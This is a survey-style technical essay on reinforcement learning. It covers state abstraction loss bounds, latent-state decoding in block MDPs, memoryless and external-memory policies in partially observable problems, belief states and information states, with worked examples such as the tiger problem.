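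With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent's return falls short of the optimal return by at most 2, or a fifth of the highest possible return, 10. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the bound rises to 10, so it guarantees nothing.

Abel and colleagues also derive a bound for states with nearly the same rewards and transition probabilities. It is much weaker, because small differences in the probabilities of reaching many groups can add up. For 100 states, again with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives a maximum loss of about 1,800, although no agent can lose more than 10. Bisimulation is the strictest of the exact criteria, but its approximate version has the less useful guarantee.

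Actual losses can be far below the bound. In a Taxi problem with 626 states and $\gamma=0.95$, Abel and colleagues merged states with no loss of value for $\varepsilon$ between 0.02 and 0.025. At 0.02, the bound would have permitted a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. Above 0.025, performance fell sharply. They attribute this to Taxi's single goal, which yields no reward once the grouping hides something the agent needs to reach it. On a randomly generated problem with 100 states, no two states had identical optimal values, so exact grouping merged none of them. As $\varepsilon$ increased, both the number of groups and the agent's return fell gradually, since many policies were nearly optimal.

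Abel and colleagues built all these groupings by solving the full problem first, so their experiments show how much detail a good policy can do without, but not that discarding it makes learning faster. The conditions in their bounds are sufficient for a small loss, but an agent could violate all of them and still do well. Abel and colleagues leave open which conditions are necessary.

### Whether learning requires discarding detail

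An agent that treats every observation as a separate state has to learn about each one separately. Suppose a machine repeatedly shows one of 1,000 pictures, and for each picture one of two buttons gives a reward of 1. If a coin toss determined the correct button for each picture, the agent can only guess the first time it sees a picture, and loses an average of 0.5 reward. Once it has seen every picture, its expected regret is at least 500. With 10,000 pictures, it would be at least 5,000.

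Now suppose every picture shows a cat or a dog and the correct button depends only on the animal. An agent that can already tell cats from dogs has to guess only twice, so its expected regret can be as low as 1. Its regret is lower because it applies what it learns from one picture to all the others of the same animal.

This dependence on the number of states holds generally in tabular learning, where the learner keeps separate estimates for each state. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, observe that tabular algorithms guaranteed to explore efficiently need a number of interactions that grows polynomially with the number of observed states. They cite lower bounds from 2010 and 2012 showing that some such growth is unavoidable unless the problem has additional structure. A camera produces so many distinct images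 that a tabular learner may never see the same one twice.

In a block MDP, a small number of hidden states generate a possibly infinite number of observations. Each observation can come from only one hidden state, so the agent doesn't need memory to work out which state it is in, only a decoder that maps observations to hidden states. *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (2025) uses a very similar problem, in which the agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid and sees its position highlighted in a noisy 30-by-30-pixel image. There are only 100 positions, but noise makes almost every image different.

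The algorithm of Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues learns the decoder without ever seeing the hidden states. It works through an episode one time step at a time:

1. It tries actions from the states it has already found and records the observations that follow.
2. It trains a function to predict, from each new observation, which earlier state and action led to it. Observations from the same hidden state should produce the same prediction.
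3. It clusters the predictions and treats each cluster as a hidden state.
4. It estimates the transitions between clusters and plans a route to each one, which gives it starting points for the next time step.

Two hidden states at the same time step must differ in how the agent reaches them, or the clustering cannot separate them. If transitions between hidden states are deterministic, this condition always holds. In that case the number of episodes needed for a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal is at most of order

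$$M^2K^2H\log|\mathcal G|+\frac{MKH^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $M$ is the largest number of hidden states at any time step, $K$ is the number of actions, $H$ is the length of an episode, and $\mathcal G$ is the set of functions the learner may use to interpret observations. The number of possible observations does not appear. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the general point simply: once the agent has a good decoder, guarantees for tabular learning apply with the number of hidden states in place of the number of observations.

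But the bound can still depend on the number of observations through $\log|\mathcal G|$. There are $M^{N}$ ways to assign $N$ observations to $M$ hidden states, so if the learner has to consider every assignment, $\log|\mathcal G| = N\log M$ and the bound grows with the number of observations. The learner is efficient only if it starts with a much smaller set of candidates, such as linear functions or neural networks of a certain size, and that set includes a good one. It therefore has to begin with a restricted idea of what a relevant difference could look like, though it does not have to know in advance which details are irrelevant.

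Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the algorithm on a "combination lock" with three hidden states per step and four actions. One state is a dead end, and two of the four actions in each of the other states lead to it. In one version, the observation identifies the hidden state but also contains $H$ random bits. At $H=20$, the three hidden states at each step can produce about three million different observations.

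For comparison, ordinary Q-learning had direct access to the hidden states, without the random bits, so it had a perfect abstraction from the start. It still could not solve locks of 15 or more steps within 100,000 episodes. In a deterministic lock of 15 steps, only one action sequence in $2^{15}$, or 32,768, can lead to a reward, so an agent acting at random would follow such a sequence about three times in 100,000 episodes. The algorithm that learned its own decoder did much better because it explored systematically.

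### A good representation can still leave learning hard

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that compact features do not guarantee efficient learning, even when they can express an optimal policy exactly. In their example, the states form a binary tree with $H$ levels. The agent starts at the root and turns left or right at each level. One of the $2^{H-1}$ states at the bottom gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are zero.

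An optimal policy can use just one number per level, $+1$ for left or $-1$ for right, to stay on the path to the reward. Away from that path every action is equally useless, so the agent loses nothing by applying the same rule there. It can therefore merge all the states on the same level, a form of state abstraction that reduces more than a million states to 20 groups when $H=20$.

Learning which policy to use is still slow, because only the reward shows whether a turn was correct. With 20 levels there are 524,288 possible endpoints, and an agent that tries them in random order needs about 262,000 attempts on average. Du, Kakade and colleagues prove that the number of attempts grows exponentially with $H$ even if the agent knows the whole tree and only has to find the reward. They prove similar results for features that approximately predict the values of every policy, unless the approximation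 is accurate enough.

A finer abstraction would make the problem easy. If the groups also preserved optimal values, each level below the root would have one group for the state on the correct path and one for all the others. The agent could then see after each turn whether it had left the path, and systematic exploration would soon find the reward. But someone who could supply these groups would already know the path, so the difficulty would shift from learning the path to finding the abstraction.

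Du, Kakade and colleagues also compare learning from reward with imitation. If the agent can watch an expert who follows the optimal policy, the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially. In the tree, a single demonstration is enough for the agent to learn using the same 20 groups, which are almost useless when it learns from reward alone.

### Irrelevant detail in images

Most current agents that learn from images use neural networks, which have no explicit list of groups. To test whether these agents ignore irrelevant detail, researchers add distractions to the images. *StarWM* (2026) uses the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that an agent must learn to move. The agent receives 64-by-64-pixel colour images. The clean condition keeps the simulator's usual background. In the hardest condition, a natural video replaces both the background and the ground, advancing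 one frame per simulator step.

The video has no effect on the body or the reward, so bisimulation would ignore it. A neural network may not, because the video is predictable from one frame to the next. *StarWM* warns that methods which look for consistency over time may learn to follow the background. A comparison condition keeps the visual clutter but removes this predictability, which separates the effect of a crowded image from that of a moving scene. Agents train for one million steps in the clean and comparison conditions and three million with the continuous video, to give them time to converge. The larger budget is a design choice, not a measure of how much the video slows learning.

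Some training methods encourage a network to retain the background. Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment, trains its internal state to reconstruct the images. If a robot arm covers 5% of the pixels, the other 95% also contribute to the reconstruction error, even when only the arm matters. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) criticises this as an incentive to "remember everything", since the internal state is trained to carry any past information that helps to predict pixels. The paper replaces this objective with one based on bisimulation. It reports strong performance on control tasks with heavy distractions and on simulated robot manipulation, without artificially altered training images. It also reports that the learned features retain what matters for the task and discard irrelevant variation. These are the paper's claims about how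 well its own training method performs, and they do not show that an agent has to learn a bisimulation to succeed.

Without a special objective, a network that learns values may not learn to ignore distractions, because it sees a limited number of images during training. If a red curtain happens to appear in most of the successful episodes, the network may learn to associate red with high value. Training may not correct this until the agent sees red curtains in unsuccessful episodes too. *DeGuV* (2025), which studies robot manipulation, argues that distractions leave the optimal values unchanged, so training a network to satisfy the Bellman equation also teaches it to mask them. This holds if the network's values are correct for every image, since changing an irrelevant background then cannot change them.

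Whether a network's learned features count as an abstraction depends on how strictly one applies the definition. A state abstraction puts several states in the same group, but a network that turns images into lists of real numbers will rarely give two different images exactly the same list, so on a strict reading it may merge nothing. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm does produce an abstraction in the strict sense, even when it uses a neural network, because it clusters the network's outputs. On a looser reading that considers only actions, every deterministic policy with four actions sorts all possible images into at most four groups. Every such agent then has an abstraction, whatever happens inside it, so the claim that agents need one has very little content.

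A network can retain a distinction between situations without using it, so it is more informative to test for retention and use separately. To test for use, an experimenter can show the network the same arm position against different backgrounds and check whether its action changes. To test for retention, the experimenter can check whether a separate classifier can identify the background from the network's internal features. The classifier may succeed even if the action never changes. The reward argument applies only to distinctions that affect the agent's actions, so a network with spare capacity can keep information about the background in its features and still earn the highest possible return.

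## What an agent without internal memory can earn

A memoryless agent can respond to what it currently observes, such as dirt on a plate, but it has to treat two situations alike if they look the same. Depending on the environment, it may lose none of the reward it could have earned, or nearly all of it. It can sometimes make up part of the loss by acting at random, or by leaving a record in its surroundings and reading it later.

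### Two states that look the same

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) analyses a problem with two actions, A and B, and two states that produce the same observation. Taking A in the first state or B in the second gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state. The other action in each state gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is.

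Take $R=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that can see the state always picks the rewarding action and earns $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$.

A deterministic memoryless policy can only repeat one action. An agent that starts in the first state and always chooses A earns 1 once, then stays in the second state and loses 1 at every step. Its return is $1-(0.9+0.81+\dots)=1-9=-8$. If it starts in the second state, it loses 1 at every step from the beginning, and its return is −10.

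An agent that flips a fair coin at every step has an expected reward of 0 in either state, so its expected return is 0. An agent that alternates between A and B earns 1 at every step if it begins with the right action. If it begins with the wrong one, it loses 1, stays in the same state, and earns 1 at every later step, for a return of $-1+9=8$.

| Policy | Return from the better starting state | Return from the worse starting state |
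|---|---|---|
| Best action with the state visible | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate between A and B | 10 | 8 |
| Flip a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same action | −8 | −10 |

Alternating works because the agent's last action determines its current state. After A, the agent is always in the second state, whether it just moved there or was there already, and after B it is always in the first. An agent with one bit of internal memory, used to record its last action, can therefore earn the full reward from the second step onwards.

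If both starting states are equally likely, the alternating agent earns 9 on average, compared with 10 for an agent that sees the state and 0 for the coin flipper. Memory would therefore recover 9 of the 10 units that the coin flipper loses. It cannot recover the remaining unit, because the agent never observes the starting state.

All these returns are proportional to $R$, so Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can produce an arbitrarily large loss. Scaling up the rewards increases the losses in any problem, but here the loss is also large relative to the range of possible returns. Returns in this problem lie between −10 and 10, and repeating one action loses at least 18 of those 20 units. This minimum share equals the discount factor, so it approaches 100% as the agent gives more weight to the future.

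### When a coin flip can replace memory

For a single decision between two contexts, the expected loss changed linearly with the probability of choosing A, so a random choice could never beat the better fixed action. In the two-state problem, the coin flip beats both fixed actions by at least 8. Randomising can help here because the agent's choices affect which state it faces next.

If the agent chooses A with probability $p$ at every step, it spends a fraction $1-p$ of its time in the first state, where A is right, and $p$ in the second, where A is wrong. The more it favours A, the more time it spends where A loses. Its long-run average reward per step is

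$$(1-p)(2p-1)+p(1-2p)=-(2p-1)^2.$$

This curve peaks at $p=0.5$, a coin flip. That policy is also the best memoryless one for discounted return when both starting states are equally likely. If the agent always starts in the first state, it does slightly better by choosing A about 53% of the time, which gives a return of about 0.03.

Randomisation keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it doesn't help the agent identify which state it is in. It doesn't help in the T-maze, where a single choice at the junction decides the reward.

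Singh and colleagues count alternation as using memory because the agent must remember how much time has passed. However, if the agent could see a clock, the rule "A on even steps, B on odd steps" would depend only on its current observation. The two-state problem therefore requires memory only if the agent cannot see a clock.

If the agent can see a clock, it also doesn't need to randomise in any problem with a fixed number of steps. Each combination of time and observation then occurs at most once per episode, so the expected return is again linear in the action probabilities for that combination when all other choices are held fixed. Choosing the best action for each combination in turn therefore produces a deterministic policy that does at least as well. So acting at random can help a memoryless agent only when it may meet the same observation several times in an episode and cannot tell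 the visits apart.

### Finding the best memoryless policy

In an MDP, an agent can improve its action in each state separately. When observations hide the state, changing the action for one observation changes how likely each state is given the other observations, so the agent's actions have to be chosen jointly. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) cites a 1994 result by Michael Littman that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows polynomially with its size. Most computer scientists believe that none exists.

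Finding the best policy with memory belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe are even harder than finding the best memoryless policy. Giving up memory therefore makes the search smaller, but still hard. An agent with four actions and 30 possible observations has $4^{30}$, or about $1.2\times10^{18}$, deterministic memoryless policies.

Learning such a policy from experience is also difficult. Singh and colleagues describe two observations that both lead to a third without any immediate reward. After one, a reward of 2 reliably follows a step later, and after the other it does not. A learner that looks only one step ahead, as Q-learning does, gives both the same value and never learns that one is better.

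An eligibility trace can solve this problem by passing the later reward directly back to the earlier observation. In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, Loch and Singh (1998) used Sarsa($\lambda$), a standard algorithm of this kind, to learn memoryless policies for problems that other researchers had used to study memory.

### How much reward the lack of memory loses

In one of Loch and Singh's tests, the agent has to reach a goal in a nine-by-six grid with obstacles, and can see only the eight squares around it. Many squares look the same, so only 30 distinct observations occur. Loch and Singh added up the steps to the goal from all 46 possible starting squares. If the agent can see its position, the best policy takes 404 steps in total, or 8.8 per start. Sarsa($\lambda$) found a memoryless policy that takes 416, or 9.0 per start. Littman's exhaustive method had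 already established that no deterministic memoryless policy does better.

Memory can save the agent at most 3% of its steps here. The squares that look alike mostly require the same move, much like the corridor squares in the T-maze. The agent makes a small detour near the goal because it has to move up from a square that looks the same as one four steps below the goal.

A smaller maze gives a very different result. It has 11 squares in a four-by-three grid. Apart from recognising the goal and a penalty square, the agent sees only whether there is a wall immediately to its left or right. It gets 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching the penalty square and −0.04 for any other move. It moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to one side or the other 20% of the time.

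Loch and Singh checked all 4,096 deterministic memoryless policies and found that the best earns an average of 0.024 per step. When the agent also remembers its previous observation, the best policy earns 0.1124, almost five times as much. Remembering a second past observation adds nothing. The highest average they report for any method on this maze is 0.12, from one that tracks the belief state, and the best policy with one remembered observation earns 94% of that.

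The memoryless agent does badly because three squares look the same and one of them is next to the penalty. Going north is the safe choice in that square, so the agent has to go north in all three. In the upper left corner, it therefore bumps into the wall repeatedly until it happens to slip sideways. The randomness of its movements gets it out of the corner, as the coin flip did in the two-state problem, but only after many wasted steps.

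Loch and Singh's third test is an office with 22 locations. The agent can face four ways in each, which together with the goal gives 89 states. It senses nearby obstacles, but its observation is correct only 70% of the time. Each evaluation consisted of 251 attempts of up to 251 steps. Loch and Singh compared their memoryless policy with earlier policies that Littman and colleagues had found using belief states:

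| Policy | Attempts that reached the goal | Median steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, from Sarsa($\lambda$) | 77% | 73 |
| Best purely belief-based policy | 44.6% | More than 251 |
| Hybrid method | 58.6% | 51 |

The memoryless policy reached the goal most often, although the hybrid method had a lower median. This result is evidence about the methods available in the 1990s, not about the value of memory. An agent with memory can always ignore its memory and follow the memoryless policy, so the best policy with memory earns at least as much. The belief-based methods had to approximate that best policy, and evidently did so poorly.

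Loch and Singh suggest that most well-designed engineering problems may have good policies that use little or no memory. This is plausible, since engineers try to choose sensors that give a robot the information it needs. But it is a conjecture, and their own small maze is an example where memoryless policies do not do well.

Van Zuijlen and Antunes later reported that a method for computing memoryless policies, published by Cohen and Parmentier in 2023, came within 20% of the optimal value on 60% of a large set of POMDPs. This is less direct evidence because the method replans as it goes, so its later plans may use information from earlier steps. Even with this possible advantage, it fell more than 20% short on the other 40%.

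Van Zuijlen and Antunes's algorithm starts with any deterministic policy and improves it one time step at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely each hidden state is and how valuable each action would be in that state, then picks the best action for each observation. It sweeps forwards and backwards through the episode until the policy stops changing. No update lowers the return, but the final policy may be only a local optimum, meaning that no change at a single time step would improve it.

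On a randomly generated problem with 200 states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 steps, the algorithm took 0.7 seconds, while a method that gradually adjusts action probabilities took 516 seconds to reach the same return. On a problem small enough to check all 16.8 million policies, the algorithm found the best one. The speedup is over other ways of finding memoryless policies, and the experiments do not measure how much memory would have increased the return.

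The policies also depend on the time step, so the agent has a clock. In the two-state problem, such a policy can alternate between A and B and earn at least 8, while a policy without a clock earns about 0. Van Zuijlen and Antunes note that researchers disagree about whether random memoryless policies generally beat deterministic ones. They choose deterministic policies because safety-critical applications need predictable behaviour. With a clock and a fixed number of steps, this choice does not lower the best achievable return.

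### Writing to an external store

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) give a reinforcement learning agent one or more external bits to use as reminders, much as a person might leave a book by the door. The agent sees the bits' values as part of each observation and has extra actions that change them, while its policy remains memoryless.

In their main example, a cart drives to a loading point, picks up a load and returns to deliver it. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, so a location halfway along looks the same in both directions. It can solve this with one bit, which it sets at the unloading point and clears at the loading point, driving right while the bit is set and left while it is clear. In a version with five locations, most training runs settled on the shortest possible trip of nine steps, though a few runs found it and later lost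 it.

An external store also gives the learner more to learn. If the agent can rewrite the whole store at each step, every additional bit doubles the number of possible actions. Four ordinary actions and three bits make 32 combinations. Peshkin and colleagues added a second loading point where the cart received a punishment. One of their two algorithms then consistently found nearly optimal policies, but the other, a version of Sarsa, did not.

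*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) explains why a freely writable store can be hard to use. In one of its tasks, every observation is the same and the agent earns 1 only if it performs actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The agent can save its latest action in a store that holds one action. An optimal policy is to perform and save action 1, perform and save action 2, then perform action 3.

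Now suppose the agent performs and saves action 2 first. The store then has the same contents as it would after actions 1 and 2, so Q-learning predicts a reward after action 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values this shortcut at 0.9 and the correct sequence at 0.81, because the shortcut appears to be one step faster, but the shortcut earns nothing. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiment, Q-learning kept switching between the optimal policy and one that earned no reward.

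Letting the agent write arbitrary bits makes such mistakes easier, because it can record events that never took place. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore propose a store in which the agent decides only whether to save its current observation, so it can forget events but not invent them. In several tasks, agents with this store learned more reliably than those with a common type of recurrent network. But even when a store is large enough for an optimal policy, the agent may learn a worse one.

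Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the best memoryless policy with a sufficiently expressive external store earns as much as the best policy that uses the entire history. Whether this agent has internal memory depends on whether the store counts as part of the agent, but the system and its reward are the same either way.

The argument from reward still holds after this change of boundary, but its conclusion is weaker. An external record makes the observation differ between the situations, so the agent doesn't need internal memory. Information about the history must still persist somewhere the agent can see it when needed. If the agent leaves a mark at the start of the T-maze, for example, the mark doesn't help at the junction unless the agent can see it from there.

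### Trails and landmarks

A record can be part of the ordinary environment rather than a special store. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees a different observation came earlier. In the paper's example, a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she later sees the fold, she can infer that she previously saw the page unfolded.

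Their main theorem is about a history $H$ with $m$ observations, where $m>1$ and at least one of the observations is an artifact. It states that there is a shorter sequence $H'$, with $m-1$ observations, such that

$$I(O_{t+1};H)=I(O_{t+1};H').$$

Here $O_{t+1}$ is the next observation, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The shorter sequence therefore predicts the next observation as well as the longer one.

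The proof removes from $H$ the earlier observation $O_{t-k}$ that the artifact guarantees, leaving $H'$. The information in $H$ is the information in $H'$ plus whatever $O_{t-k}$ adds once $H'$ is known. This addition is zero because the artifact is still in $H'$ and determines $O_{t-k}$. In the T-maze, a lamp at the junction that repeats the signal's colour would be an artifact. An agent that sees the lamp could forget the original signal without losing any information.

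The theorem is about redundancy, and does not show that an artifact raises the agent's reward or reduces the number of parameters it needs. The proof also assumes that the artifact reveals with certainty what the agent observed at a particular earlier step, whereas footprints usually show that someone passed but not exactly when.

Martin and colleagues test whether an agent can move memory into its environment. The agent has to find a fixed goal in a 13-by-13 grid and earns a reward of 1 each time it gets there. Each square has its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The agent sees a small area around itself and chooses actions from the current observation alone. They vary the number of parameters the agent can learn, and conclude that an agent has moved memory into the environment if it does at least as well with a visible artifact as an agent with more learnable parameters does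 without one.

Their simplest agents use Q-learning with one weight for each visible pixel and action. The table gives their average total reward over 30 runs:

| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path visible | Fixed random path | Landmarks | Agent's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 146 | 193 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 3,900 | 2,368 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 8,292 | 7,657 | 7,599 |
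| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 8,102 | 7,475 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 9,005 | 8,509 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path visible, an agent with 16 weights earned more than three times as much reward as an agent with 64 weights and no visible path. This difference concerns learned parameters, not internal memory of the current history. The goal never moves and the pixel patterns distinguish the squares, so an agent that can tell the patterns apart can identify its location without remembering earlier steps. Such memory would add little. The path helps because "follow the line" takes fewer parameters to express than a separate rule for each square.

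For these agents, the number of weights also determines how much of the image they see. An agent with 16 weights sees a patch of four by four pixels, and one with 576 weights sees the full 24 by 24. The path may therefore compensate for a small field of view as well as limited storage. The field of view can't be the whole explanation, because Martin and colleagues also tested neural networks that all received the full image. The shortest path raised their average reward at every network size, though usually by a much smaller proportion.

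A visible shortest path also seems unlikely to tell the agent about its own past, because the path is there before the agent takes its first step. It leads to the goal, like a signpost that helps a traveller who has never been there. The landmarks do not record anyone's movements, and probably help by making places easier to tell apart. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can only read the fixed artifacts, and suggest that reading may be more fundamental than writing when an agent learns to navigate. A simpler interpretation is that more informative observations make the maze easier to learn.

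The fading trail is the most relevant test because it is the only artifact that the agent produces itself. An agent with 256 weights and a trail earned 7,599, significantly more than the 6,434 earned by an agent with 400 weights and no trail. This was the only significant saving in weights that Martin and colleagues found with the trail. The comparison favours the trail, because agents without one did worse with 400 weights than with 256. When both agents have 256 weights, the trail's advantage is 757 with a standard error of about 530, which is not significant at the 5% level.

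### Keeping time without a clock

Martin and colleagues claim that there was no earlier empirical evidence of reinforcement learning agents using their environment as memory. They discuss Peshkin and colleagues' work but set it aside because it gives the agent an explicit store. However, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, had already found that an agent with neither internal memory nor such a store could measure time by moving its gaze.

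An agent without internal memory can use its position to record a signal. In a T-maze with a corridor two squares wide, for example, it could walk along the left side after a red signal and the right side after a green one. If it can see which side it is on, a memoryless policy can keep it there and choose the correct turn at the junction. This is impossible in the usual narrow corridor.

In Deverett and colleagues' task, the agent looks at a simulated screen and chooses small eye movements. It sees two flashes, 10 to 100 frames apart, and must then wait for the same interval before looking at a target. The flashes are brief, so the agent cannot see them while it waits.

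A recurrent agent learned the task almost perfectly. It kept its gaze nearly still while measuring the interval, and its internal activity rose during the interval and fell during the wait, like a timer. An agent without recurrence also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash, its gaze began to move along a regular path. At the second flash, its gaze turned onto another path, which took longer to reach the target if the interval had been longer.

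Where the agent looked depended on how much time had passed, and affected what it saw next. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, the biological term for animals coordinating through traces they leave in their environment. The reward did not specify that the agent should use its gaze this way. Martin and colleagues' claim that evidence was absent is therefore too strong, but their work adds a way to measure how many parameters an artifact saves, which Deverett and colleagues did not attempt.

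In surroundings that respond predictably, a deterministic memoryless agent that returns to an earlier observation will repeat the same movements until something visible changes. It can therefore count at most as many steps as it has distinct observations to pass through. Acting at random removes this limit but makes the timing imprecise. An agent that stops waiting with probability 0.1 at each step waits ten steps on average, but it stops at exactly the tenth step less than 4% of the time.

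*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Its agents cook soup in a kitchen where the oven has a hidden timer. Agents with recurrent networks and enough memory succeeded at the timing tasks, while an agent without recurrence showed only limited ability. This may be partly because the kitchen has only 12 or 15 squares, some of which contain counters, so there are few positions that could serve as a clock.

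An agent can nevertheless solve one of these tasks without any sense of time. It earns a reward of 1 when it delivers the soup, and opening the oven too early has no penalty. As Pednekar and colleagues point out, checking the oven at every step until the soup is ready is an optimal policy. They also record when the agent first checks the oven, because an agent that has learned the cooking time and one that checks at every step can earn the same reward.

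## What has to be remembered, and how much

An agent that cannot leave a record in its surroundings has to keep one internally. It could store its entire history, but with four actions and four observations, each step can go 16 ways, which gives more than a trillion possible histories after ten steps. Most of this information doesn't affect what the agent should do next. In the T-maze, the agent can forget everything except the colour of the signal. How much an agent can safely forget depends on what the past reveals about the hidden state and whether that affects the reward.

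### The belief state

When observations do not reveal the state, an agent that knows how its environment works can calculate the probability of each state. Together, these probabilities are called the belief state. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman divide an agent into an estimator that updates the belief state and a policy that chooses an action based on it.

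If the agent has belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state $s'$:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}.$$

The sum is the probability that the action led to $s'$, before the agent takes the observation into account. Multiplying by $O(o\mid s',a)$ gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The update uses only the previous belief, the latest action and the latest observation, so the agent can discard each observation after using it.

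Cassandra and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, with a goal at square 2. The agent can move left or right and sees only whether it is at the goal. After each visit to the goal it restarts in one of the other three squares at random, so it gives each of them a probability of 1/3. If it moves right and does not see the goal, it cannot have started in square 1. Either it moved from square 0 to square 1, or it bumped into the wall and stayed in square 3, and each has a probability of 1/2. If it moves right again and still does not see the goal, it must be in square 3.

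Two histories that produce the same belief are interchangeable for an agent that maximises expected return. The expected reward of action $a$ is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, which depends on the history only through the belief $b$. The probability of each possible next observation, and therefore of each next belief, also depends on the history only through $b$. The beliefs form an MDP whose current state the agent always knows, so remembering how it arrived at a belief cannot raise its return. The agent also cannot collect more reward by choosing to believe it is in a good state, because Bayes' rule determines its beliefs.

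The belief state is enough for optimal action, but it often contains more than the agent needs. In the row of four squares, an optimal policy is to repeat "right, right, left" until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent only has to remember its place in the pattern. In another of Cassandra and colleagues' examples, the goal is in the bottom right corner of a four-by-four grid and all the other squares look alike. The optimal policy alternates between moving down and moving right. The agent's belief changes along the way, but the agent needs only one bit of memory to choose the next move.

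### Listening for a tiger

The tiger problem, which Cassandra and colleagues adapted from an older puzzle, shows how an agent can accumulate unreliable evidence. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, which incurs a small penalty. Listening indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

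Suppose that the good door pays 10, the tiger's door −100, and each act of listening −1. After one sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth

$$0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5.$$

If a second sound also comes from the left, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}\approx0.97,$$

and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7. The agent should therefore not open a door after a single sound, but it can profitably open one after two that agree.

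The order of the sounds makes no difference. If $n_L$ sounds have come from the left and $n_R$ from the right, the odds that the tiger is on the left are

$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^{n_L-n_R}.$$

A sound from the right cancels one from the left, so the agent only has to remember the difference between the two counts. Twenty sounds can occur in more than a million left-right sequences, but these give only 21 possible differences.

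| Lead of one side over the other | Probability that the tiger is on the leading side | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

The optimal policy that Cassandra and colleagues computed opens a door as soon as the count for one side is two higher than the count for the other. The agent therefore has to distinguish only five differences between the counts, from −2 to 2.

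With the rewards above, an agent earns more per step by waiting for a lead of two than by waiting for a lead of three. Opening is worth 9.4 at a lead of three, but the extra listening incurs a penalty and delays the next round. An agent that waits for a lead of two listens 2.7 times per round on average and earns about 1.08 per step, while one that waits for three listens 4.2 times and earns about 0.98. If there were only one round and no discounting, waiting for three would be better, with an expected total of 5.2 against 4.0, and the agent would have to distinguish seven differences.

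How much the agent must remember therefore depends on the rewards as well as on what it cannot see. Cassandra and colleagues found that as the penalty for meeting the tiger shrinks, the best policy is to listen only once, and eventually not to listen at all, which leaves the agent with nothing to remember. When hearing becomes less reliable, the best policy is to listen more.

### Summaries that predict

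To compute a belief state, an agent has to know the transition and observation probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, consider any summary $z$ of the history that the agent can update from its previous value, the latest action and the latest observation. They call the summary an information state if it has two properties:

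$$\mathbb E[r_t\mid h_t,a_t]=\hat r(z_t,a_t),\qquad \Pr(z_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=\hat P(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t).$$

In words, the summary $z$ must predict both the next reward and its own next value as accurately as the full history does. If it does, the best policy that uses only $z$ earns as much as the best policy that uses the full history. As with beliefs, this is because the values of $z$ form an MDP whose current state the agent always knows.

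The belief state is an information state, and so is the difference between counts in the tiger problem. For example, when one count leads by one, the next sound extends the lead to two with probability $0.85^2+0.15^2=0.745$, no matter which sounds produced the lead. An agent can track this difference without knowing that its hearing is 85% accurate, but the agent or its designer has to discover that the difference is what it should track.

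A window of recent observations is not always an information state. Suppose the agent remembers only the last two sounds, and both came from the left. If they were the only sounds since it last opened a door, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97. If a sound from the right came before them, the probability is only 0.85 and the agent should keep listening, but its window is the same in both cases.

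An agent can also act optimally with less than an information state. In the four-by-four grid, the bit that records whether to go down or right next is enough to choose the best action but not to predict the reward, because the chance of reaching the goal on the next step depends on how long the agent has been walking. Similarly, some state abstractions preserve the best action without preserving the whole model.

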